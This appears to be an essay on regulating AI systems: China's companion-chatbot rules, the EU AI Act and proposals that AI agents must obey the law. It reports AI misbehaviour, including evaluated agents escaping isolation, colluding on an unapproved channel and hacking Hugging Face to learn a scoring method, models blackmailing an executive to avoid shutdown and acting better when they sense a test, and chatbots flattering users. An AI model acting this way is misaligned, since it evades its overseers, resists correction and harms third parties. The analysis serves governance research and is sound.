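Several of China's largest companies withdrew their companion features before the rules took effect. ByteDance scheduled Doubao's custom characters to end on 15 July. Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Alibaba announced that it would disable Qwen's human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July. Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June.

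Doubao attributed the closure to product adjustments, but Chinese state media confirmed that the companies were complying with the rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*. Users protested at losing their chat histories. Doubao's users had until 15 October before their data became unrecoverable in the app.

ByteDance stayed in the companion business. Doubao's notice sent users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The companies may have wanted to keep their main assistants within the exemption for work and information tools. Custom characters are also hard to control because users write them, and virtual boyfriends and girlfriends were among the most popular. The withdrawals show that the rules changed what large companies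 offered, but not whether any company changed what it rewards a chatbot for or whether users became less dependent.

Officials had acted against companion apps before these rules existed. In June 2025 they summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an AI chat app, after reports that the app had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist (Dong and Wang, 2026, *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*). Under the Measures, authorities may issue such a summons, and a company that receives one must correct the problem.

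### A rule about the objective, with vague terms

The case for the Chinese approach is that it targets the design choices that cause harm. Dong and Wang describe how providers tune their algorithms to favour replies that match a user's views, because agreement keeps people in the app longer. They call this pandering a choice built into the product, and cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering AI replies made people less willing to repair their relationships. A content filter would not catch this, since each sentence may be harmless, and a lawsuit over chatbot harm helps only after somebody has been hurt.

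But the terms are vague. Dong and Wang criticise "emotional interaction" as too abstract, and suggest asking whether a service builds a continuing relationship with a particular user for its own sake. An assistant that remembers a user's divorce and asks how she is coping might or might not be covered. They also point out that the final text dropped the draft's definition of a provider. A company that supplies only the underlying model can't be sure it has the same duties as the company that built the companion. The list of forbidden goals is open-ended, so officials can add others.

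More precise terms would be easier to evade. If the law banned sessions longer than two hours, for example, a company could train its chatbot to bring users back every 90 minutes. Some discretion is probably unavoidable in a rule about goals, so it matters who exercises it and whether anyone can challenge the decision.

In China the same officials also enforce political goals. Article 8 forbids content that violates socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Training data must also conform to socialist core values. A regulator could use an assessment meant to detect dependence to pressure a company whose chatbot discusses politics too freely. If the regulator ordered the chatbot suspended, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the reason was dependence or politics.

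A legislature elsewhere could copy the ban on designing for dependence without copying the political rules, since the duties on exits, reminders and minors do not rely on them. It would still have to decide whether a company that knowingly causes dependence counts as having dependence as a goal, and let companies contest such a finding before an independent court.

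## How the EU AI Act regulates purposes and powerful models

China's companion rules cover one kind of product, while the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers almost every AI system supplied or used in the EU, including those of foreign companies. EU lawmakers first wrote a product-safety law based on what each system is for, then added a chapter for models that have no particular purpose.

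### Duties that follow from the intended purpose

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of its use. Officials determine this purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a company describes its software as a "text sorter" in the manual but advertises it to recruiters as a way to rank applicants, the software has a hiring purpose.

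That purpose makes it *high-risk*. An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and border control. AI used as a safety component in a lift, a medical device or another regulated product may also be high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show before sale that the system meets the requirements. The provider would have none of these duties if it sold the same ranking software for sorting a library's catalogue.

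This design gives the provider some control over its own duties, because they depend on how it describes the system's intended purpose. The Act limits this control in two ways. A customer who uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes over the provider's duties, and the provider of a high-risk system must plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### Ten prohibited practices

Article 5 forbids some practices outright. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the last two since 2 December 2026:

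- manipulating people with subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation;
- scoring people on their behaviour or character in a way that leads to unjustified or unrelated mistreatment;
- predicting from profiling or personality traits alone that someone will commit a crime;
- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database;
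- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to deduce race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people in public by their faces or other biometric data in real time for policing, with narrow exceptions;
- generating sexually explicit images of real people without their consent;
- generating child sexual abuse material.

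A company that breaks one of these bans faces the Act's heaviest penalty, a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The last two bans fill a gap that officials had already encountered. When manipulated sexual images from the Grok chatbot spread on X in January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

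Like the chemical weapons treaty, the Act can forbid a use of a technology without forbidding the technology itself, because several of its bans depend on context. For example, software that reads emotions from a face is illegal in a job interview but may be legal in a video game.

### "Objective, or the effect"

The ban on manipulation comes closest to a rule about a system's own goals. It covers techniques used "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" someone's behaviour. Officials must show that the system used a forbidden technique, that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that they made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely.

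Suppose a broker trains an AI assistant to earn as much commission as possible. During training, it learns that customers trade more when it falsely tells them an offer closes in four minutes. A customer believes the claim, moves €20,000 of savings into a risky product and loses €15,000.

If the law covered only objectives, the broker could answer that it wanted commissions and never told the assistant to lie. The word "effect" removes much of that defence, because officials could look at the broker's own records without having to establish the broker's intent or the model's objective. If 300 of every 1,000 customers who saw the false deadline bought the product, against 100 of every 1,000 similar customers who did not, the deadline probably changed about 200 decisions per 1,000.

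However, the word "purposefully" earlier in the sentence seems to make intent necessary. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the technique is judged objectively, so it can qualify because of how it works on people even if the provider did not wish to manipulate them. Under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, an intention to cause harm is also unnecessary. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a court could still give "purposefully" more weight, and the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices* stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

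The harm condition narrows the ban considerably. A companion chatbot that pleads with a user to stay for another half hour may well distort her behaviour, but losing half an hour is hardly significant harm. Officials would need evidence of something worse, such as isolation or a decline in her health. China's Article 10, by contrast, requires only the aim. The EU wording makes it easier to prove a violation by a company that denies any bad intention, but harder to act before anyone is at risk of serious harm. The EU ban also does not cover ordinary persuasion. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* highlights personalised advertising as one of the guidelines' main examples, and the Commission does not regard it as inherently manipulative.

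### Why general-purpose models needed their own chapter

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a scholarly note on the Act, recounts that the Commission published its draft in April 2021 and negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. ChatGPT appeared between those dates. A language model has no single purpose, so under the original scheme its developer could have avoided nearly all duties by not stating a high-risk purpose. The alternative, treating every such model as high-risk because someone might use it for hiring, would have imposed the full set of duties on harmless uses too.

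The final Act imposes duties based on the model itself. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers have further duties for models with *systemic risk*, which are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and whose harms could spread widely through the EU.

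Under Article 51, officials presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The count includes training after the main run and the production of synthetic data. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will.

With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. For example, it could submit test results showing that an inefficient training run had produced a model well behind the leaders. The developer must prove its case, and the Commission can reject the argument. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a new assessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users.

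Critics call the threshold of 10^25 operations outdated, and a rough calculation supports them. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, reaching the threshold takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of €2 per chip-hour, that costs about €14 million, before staff and failed experiments. Many companies can afford this, so the threshold no longer limits the presumption to a handful of very large ones. Officials can also designate capable models that fall below the threshold, if they notice them in time. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole Act, which makes it easier to keep current than the treaty schedules for chemicals. Until it does, the presumption will probably cover more models that are well behind the frontier, and officials will have more rebuttals to consider.

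### Developers set their own limits

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, supply and use. Providers must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models and the hardware they run on from attack.

The Act does not say how much testing is enough. Developers can turn for guidance to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is one way to demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies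 that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that they can expect more requests for information and must supply more detail.

Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, it submits a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators. If its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it must send a first report within five days.

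Each signatory decides for itself what "acceptable" means. For each danger it defines tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, a signatory might set the first tier at helping a skilled hacker work faster and the second at finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help. The signatory also states which safeguards make each tier acceptable, with a margin for error. If a model reaches the second tier before the safeguards are ready, the signatory cannot proceed as planned. A rival that set its second tier higher could still release a similar model.

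This arrangement is defensible because developers know their models better than officials do, and a tier written into law in 2024 would by now be out of date. But developers' record before the Code became enforceable was poor. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition.

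Those scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. The benchmark is also demanding for a young industry. But a company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent, so missing science cannot fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues also found that some frameworks measured risk relative to competitors. If every developer accepts whatever risk its rivals accept, they can all lower their standards together without breaking their own rules.

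The AI Office can challenge a weak framework, because Article 55 binds a company whatever it has written in its framework. But the Office has no common number to compare the framework with, so it would have to argue case by case that a tier was too high. Publishing a minimum set of tiers for all signatories would make this much easier, but it would also remove some of the flexibility that persuaded companies to sign.

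### Enforcement powers and the largest fine

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has had three main powers, which Christoph describes as a sequence.

The AI Office can first demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, as a last resort, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

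The last of these powers is a restriction in the ordinary sense, and the fines that enforce it are an incentive rule. The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but the article itself, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, puts those failures under the same 3 per cent ceiling.

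For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, 3 per cent is €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Under the deterrence condition, *p* × *f* > *g*, a one in five chance of the maximum fine deters only breaches worth less than €240 million to the developer.

Releasing a model two months early could be worth more than that. This developer takes in about €6.7 billion every two months. If skipping an evaluation raised its profit by 5 per cent of those sales, or about €333 million, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of punishment exceeded 28 per cent. Fast growth weakens the fine further, because the ceiling depends on the previous year's turnover. If that turnover had been €13 billion, the ceiling would be €390 million, and the chance of punishment would have to exceed 85 per cent.

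Withdrawing the model from the EU market could cost the developer more than the maximum fine. If the EU accounts for a quarter of its sales, three months without them costs €2.5 billion, about twice that fine. The threat of withdrawal works only if companies believe the Commission would carry it out. Withdrawal would also hurt customers who rely on the model.

### The first four months of enforcement

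AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office and a secure channel for whistleblowers on 31 July 2026, two days before its powers began. Disclosures by two AI companies that month gave the Commission an obvious first case. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

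The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. In the other, according to Mondaq, it asked more than 30 companies that had not published proper training summaries how they complied with the transparency and copyright rules.

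OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

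On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. At that date, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines against the two companies over these incidents, and no order to restrict any model.

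Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and these hacks happened during tests. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, four members of the European Parliament argue that this exemption leaves Europeans unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

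The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so whether it applies may depend on which models each company was testing. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that when a provider builds a model into its own system, the exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. But an isolated test of an unreleased model closely fits the exemption's description, so a company that lost this argument before the Commission would have good reason to take it to the EU's courts.

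### Late duties and thin staffing

Most of the Act's original, purpose-based duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also added the two newest prohibitions but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

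The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. Engineers learn little from a duty to use "suitable" training data until someone defines the word, and Prabhakar and colleagues observe that the Act's operation depends on finishing those standards. Because of the delay, there is almost no evidence yet on whether the high-risk duties prevent harm or what they cost.

Companies had also complained about the cost. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated it at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. The total, 5 to 9 per cent of the price, is a serious expense for a small firm with one product. The Omnibus simplifies the paperwork for smaller companies. For a frontier developer, the direct cost is minor. Fifty specialists at €300,000 each would cost €15 million a year, less than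 0.04 per cent of a €40 billion turnover. If compliance delays a release, the lost sales could be many times greater, so such a developer has more reason to object to slow approval than to paperwork.

The AI Office may be too small for its task. It has about 125 staff for all its work, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei considers this nowhere near enough. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. There are few frontier developers, though, and one central enforcer avoids the delays of the EU's privacy law, which 27 national systems apply. The office can also call on a European Commission panel of 60 independent experts. It is building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

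Test environments are of little use without the models, and US export controls made the EU wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos. An EU official admitted to the news agency AFP that this could happen again. American politics may also make the Commission hesitate. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. An AI Act fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would invite the same response.

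The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act gives a rough idea of how it will enforce the AI Act. It opened proceedings against X within months of the earlier law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases produced a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the proceedings still changed how platforms behaved. If the AI Act follows the same course, developers will face detailed questions in 2027 and perhaps binding commitments, but the chance of a large fine in any one year will stay low. In the calculation for the €40 billion developer, a 5 per cent chance of the maximum fine would deter only breaches worth less than €60 million.

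## Proposals that AI agents must themselves obey the law

The Chinese and EU rules apply to companies, and a company that expects to escape punishment may find it cheaper to disobey. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a further duty for the AI system itself. It would cover *AI agents*, which carry out tasks on a computer, such as sending emails, writing software and moving money. Developers would have to design these agents to refuse illegal acts, even when the user orders them.

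Requiring AI agents to obey the law is mainly a goal rule, because it limits the objectives an agent may pursue for its user. It becomes a restriction where the law allows people to deploy only agents that comply.

### Agents that would break the law for their users

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term *AI henchman* for an agent that breaks the law whenever this helps its user. Like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit, it would obey a law if breaking it would harm its user more than it helped. The henchman makes Becker's calculation on its user's behalf, so it would break the law if the chance of punishment were small enough. A law-following agent would refuse to break the law however small that chance was.

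Human accomplices are less dependable than AI henchmen because they may have scruples, or testify against their boss for a shorter sentence. An AI agent gains nothing from a plea bargain, its user may be able to erase its memory, and it could hide its crimes even from the user, who could then honestly deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect demand for AI henchmen if the law does nothing, because every legal limit an agent obeys makes it a little less useful to the person paying for it.

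Proponents worry most about governments using AI agents that would follow illegal orders. In one scenario, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election race orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent, and they steer his self-driving campaign bus off a bridge. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey that order. An aspiring dictator needs the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse, and AI agents that obeyed such orders would remove this obstacle.

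In a second example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI, that statute does not help, because it applies only to a "person". The medical staff acted in good faith, and the state itself may be immune from suit, so the prisoner may get nothing.

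The proposal extends principles that already apply to people and organisations. Under ordinary agency law, an employee has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction. States charter corporations only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve those that repeatedly break the law. The US armed forces and the FBI generally do not employ convicted felons. O'Keefe and colleagues would similarly keep AI agents out of certain government roles unless they are shown to follow the law rigorously.

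### Duties without rights

A computer program cannot currently be an agent in the legal sense, as the legal scholar Noam Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. Conversely, the law already gives babies rights but almost no duties. Slavery is the historical example of people having duties without rights, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge it and reject it as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a more acceptable precedent in Spain, where some entities have legal duties without being full legal persons. For example, an inheritance that nobody has yet accepted can owe Spanish tax.

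A legal duty imposed on an AI agent is useful as a standard for judging the people behind it, even though the program itself has no money to lose and no fear of prison. A statute could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or make a company strictly liable for deploying one that does not. Holding developers and companies responsible in this way also answers the objection that blaming the agent would let its developer escape liability.

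Some remedies would not require punishing anyone. A court could let a customer cancel a contract that an agent obtained by fraud. The government's agents could refuse to deal with agents that lack a certificate of lawfulness, and chip makers could design hardware that will not run uncertified agents.

### Lawfulness as a condition of deployment

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the event are enough when the stakes are high. Companies may escape detection or be unable to pay, as in Shavell's analysis, and governments often have immunity. They therefore propose testing agents before deployment and allowing only those that reach a minimum score. They are most confident about this for government work, but are unsure about private companies because a licensing system could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom.

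The minimum score would have to be very high. An agent that makes 10,000 legally sensitive decisions a day and acts lawfully in 99 per cent of them would still break the law 100 times a day. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 independent test cases with no failures, and the result would apply only to situations like those in the test.

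### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' conduct and reported on it in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

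A person who did this would probably break the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. People who planned the intrusion together could also face conspiracy charges. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar offence, which requires the intruder to know that the access is unauthorised. Wanting only to see how a test is marked would not be a defence, because neither offence requires an intent to harm.

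These offences require intent, which makes them hard to apply to what the agents did. The agents cannot be defendants because they are not legal persons. OpenAI's employees can be defendants, but a prosecutor would have to prove that one of them intended the intrusion, and running a badly contained test is more like carelessness. A case against OpenAI itself would face the same difficulty, because a company's criminal intent normally comes from its employees. Every element of the crime except intent could therefore be present without anyone being guilty of it.

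O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways around this. A court could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, training and written reasoning, as juries infer a person's intent from circumstances. The July agents left far more written evidence than most criminal gangs do, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its behaviour. Alternatively, the law could drop the mental element for AI agents, and courts could ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) supports a similar focus on conduct, because an agent's actions either comply with or violate the law whatever its legal status.

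The second approach is more practical, at least for hacking. An investigator can use server records to establish that an agent entered a system, then ask the system's owner whether the agent had permission. The law's purpose here is to keep intruders out, which does not require settling whether a language model has intentions. Legislators can also avoid the question of the agent's intent by regulating the developer's conduct. Some bills would let victims of agent intrusions sue for damages.

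*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged attacks, including the one on Hugging Face. It says the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and of making misleading statements about safety. Both allegations concern what the company did, so the state may not need to prove what any agent intended.

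The Hugging Face case also exposes a gap in the law-following proposal. A rule that applied only at deployment would not have covered these agents, because OpenAI was still testing them. The EU's exemption for research and testing raises the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues list development among the stages at which duties could apply, and the July intrusion is a good reason to include it.

A duty at that stage would still not specify how OpenAI should comply. Henchmen break the law to benefit their users, but these agents created a serious problem for the company running them. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this second danger. Current training methods cannot guarantee that an agent will do what its developer wants, so a developer who wants a law-abiding agent may not get one. Hacking evaluations make this harder because agents are trained or asked to break into some systems but expected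 to leave others alone. The difference is whether the owner has given permission, which an agent may not be able to tell from the system itself.

### Testing whether models obey

An agent must know the law to follow it. On LegalBench, a 2023 set of legal reasoning tests cited by O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly in 82.2 per cent of cases, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. Today's models are much more capable and can look up statutes, so agents that don't know the law are probably becoming a smaller problem than agents that know it but don't follow it.

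Developers routinely test whether their models refuse forbidden requests. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 refused 85 to 99 per cent of requests that violated its content rules, but answered only 71 to 85 per cent of acceptable ones. These figures are only indirect evidence about legal compliance, because a company's content rules forbid some lawful things and may allow some unlawful ones.

Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, came closer to testing whether AI agents act lawfully. They gave 16 models access to email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Without being asked to threaten him, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Explicit instructions against such conduct reduced blackmail but did not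 eliminate it.

The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures do not show how often models commit crimes in ordinary use. All the models are also from 2025 or earlier. More important for licensing, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass a licensing examination and break the law afterwards.

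About 58 per cent of OpenAI's agents took part in the July intrusion, which shows that newer and more capable models can still break the law on a large scale. The intrusion was not a controlled experiment, and the agents were in contact with one another, so their decisions were not independent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists tests of legal compliance in real-world settings among the field's unfinished tasks. Until such tests exist, a regulator would have no sound way to set the minimum score.

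### Using developers' own behaviour documents

Leading developers already tell their models to obey the law. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, required them to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. The 2023 version included an instruction to prefer answers with the least connection to illegal, fraudulent or manipulative activity. During training, a model compares possible answers against such principles, and the preferred answers become more likely.

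Companies write these documents themselves and can change them when they like. Kolt and colleagues complain that the choice of principles is often opaque and receives little public scrutiny. A legislature could require every developer of agents to include a rule on lawfulness and could specify which laws the rule must cover. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice moved in this direction by naming "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should consider.

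O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a lighter duty for private companies, which would have to disclose which laws, if any, they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. This would cost little, since developers already write the instructions and run many of the tests. It would also make the documents easier to enforce. If a company tells customers that its agents refuse illegal acts, but its own tests show that they often don't, a consumer protection agency could treat the statement as deceptive. California's complaint about OpenAI's public statements on safety appears to rest on a similar idea.

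Companies might respond by promising less. A lawyer could replace "our agents do not take illegal actions" with "we aim to build responsible agents", which nobody could prove false. Lawmakers would therefore need to set minimum requirements for what the document says and require test results alongside it.

### Legal methods and fiduciary duties

The survey by Kolt and colleagues, including O'Keefe, covers a broader research programme called *legal alignment*. This approach does not require a legislature to impose duties on agents, because a developer could train an agent to behave as though the laws that bind people also applied to it. Such an agent would not lie when selling a product or copy images protected by copyright when building a website.

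The programme also borrows methods from law. Suppose a developer's document forbids help with "weapons" and a museum asks its agent how a medieval catapult worked. A judge applying such a rule might consider its purpose or how earlier cases treated similar questions. Researchers are trying to give models comparable methods, for example by building collections of past decisions to guide new ones.

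Law also has existing ways to describe open-ended goals. The legal researcher John Nay argues in *Law Informs Code* (2023) for using legal standards such as fiduciary duties, which require trustees, company directors and others to act loyally and carefully for someone else. No contract can list everything a trustee should do, so courts have spent centuries deciding what loyalty requires in particular situations. Nay suggests that an agent could use those decisions to fill the gaps in its instructions.

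A traveller may ask an agent to find a good hotel without mentioning commissions. If a hotel chain pays the agent's provider for each booking, a duty of loyalty forbids the agent from favouring that chain at the traveller's expense. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) finds that computer science's theory of agents lacks such duties on loyalty and conflicts of interest, and recommends adding them to developers' methods for training models.

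In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), Nay tested models on thousands of questions drawn from US court opinions about fiduciary duties. OpenAI's newest model at the time answered 78 per cent correctly, its predecessor 73 per cent and a 2020 model 27 per cent. Recognising disloyalty in a court opinion is easier than remaining loyal during a long task, so the results mostly show that models can understand the standard.

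Fiduciary duties protect the user but do little for anyone else. A perfectly loyal agent with no other limits could break the law on its user's behalf, so a fiduciary standard needs a duty to obey the law alongside it, as human trustees and directors already have.

### Checking the law outside the agent

All these proposals depend on training an agent to behave well. Blycha and colleagues would also add legal checks outside the agent. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a registry links every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Machine-readable legal documents set out what the agent may do, and software evaluates each act against those documents and the law in force at that moment.

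Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent tries to order €80,000 of a controlled medicine. The checking software would look up which hospital is responsible for the agent, whether its authority covers that amount, and whether the law allows the sale. It could then block the order, and the hospital could withdraw the agent's authority. Checking a spending limit takes only simple arithmetic, but deciding whether a sales message is misleading takes judgement, so the software could make legal mistakes too.

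An external check does not rely on the agent's good behaviour, and it leaves a record that would help victims find out whom to sue. But it works only if the agent's actions pass through it, and the agents in the Hugging Face case communicated through a channel that nobody had approved. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they have not yet validated the design empirically. The design looks more useful for business between registered companies than for containing an agent that has escaped its test environment.

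### Which law an agent should follow

The law is often unclear. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, but courts never hear some questions, particularly about the powers of the executive. The agent would also have to ignore improper influences on a ruling, since it might otherwise predict a favourable one because the judge takes bribes. Even if the agent predicts well, someone must decide how much legal risk it may take. If it takes 100 actions that each have a 30 per cent chance of being illegal, about 30 will break the law, but an agent that refuses every action with a 1 per cent chance will be of little use to most businesses. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow some legal risk but have not settled how much.

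Laws also differ between countries. A user in Berlin may run an agent on a server in Virginia to negotiate with a supplier in Shanghai. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the server, developer, user and people affected as possible grounds for choosing the applicable law, but these may lead to different countries' laws. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI did not attempt to state a consensus in its *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

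A law may also be unjust. In China, for example, a law-following companion chatbot would have to obey the political ban on "historical nihilism". O'Keefe and colleagues defend law as a more legitimate guide than a developer's private values, and cite the anger in 2024 after Google's Gemini portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Their argument relies on elected legislatures and independent courts, so it is much weaker in countries that have neither.

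Limiting an agent's legal duty to a short list of core crimes would avoid many of these problems. Almost every country forbids murder, theft, fraud, extortion and breaking into computers, and most cases of each are clear. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise prioritize the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on compensation for harm. This limited duty would have covered the July intrusion without requiring an agent to interpret tax codes or enforce censorship.

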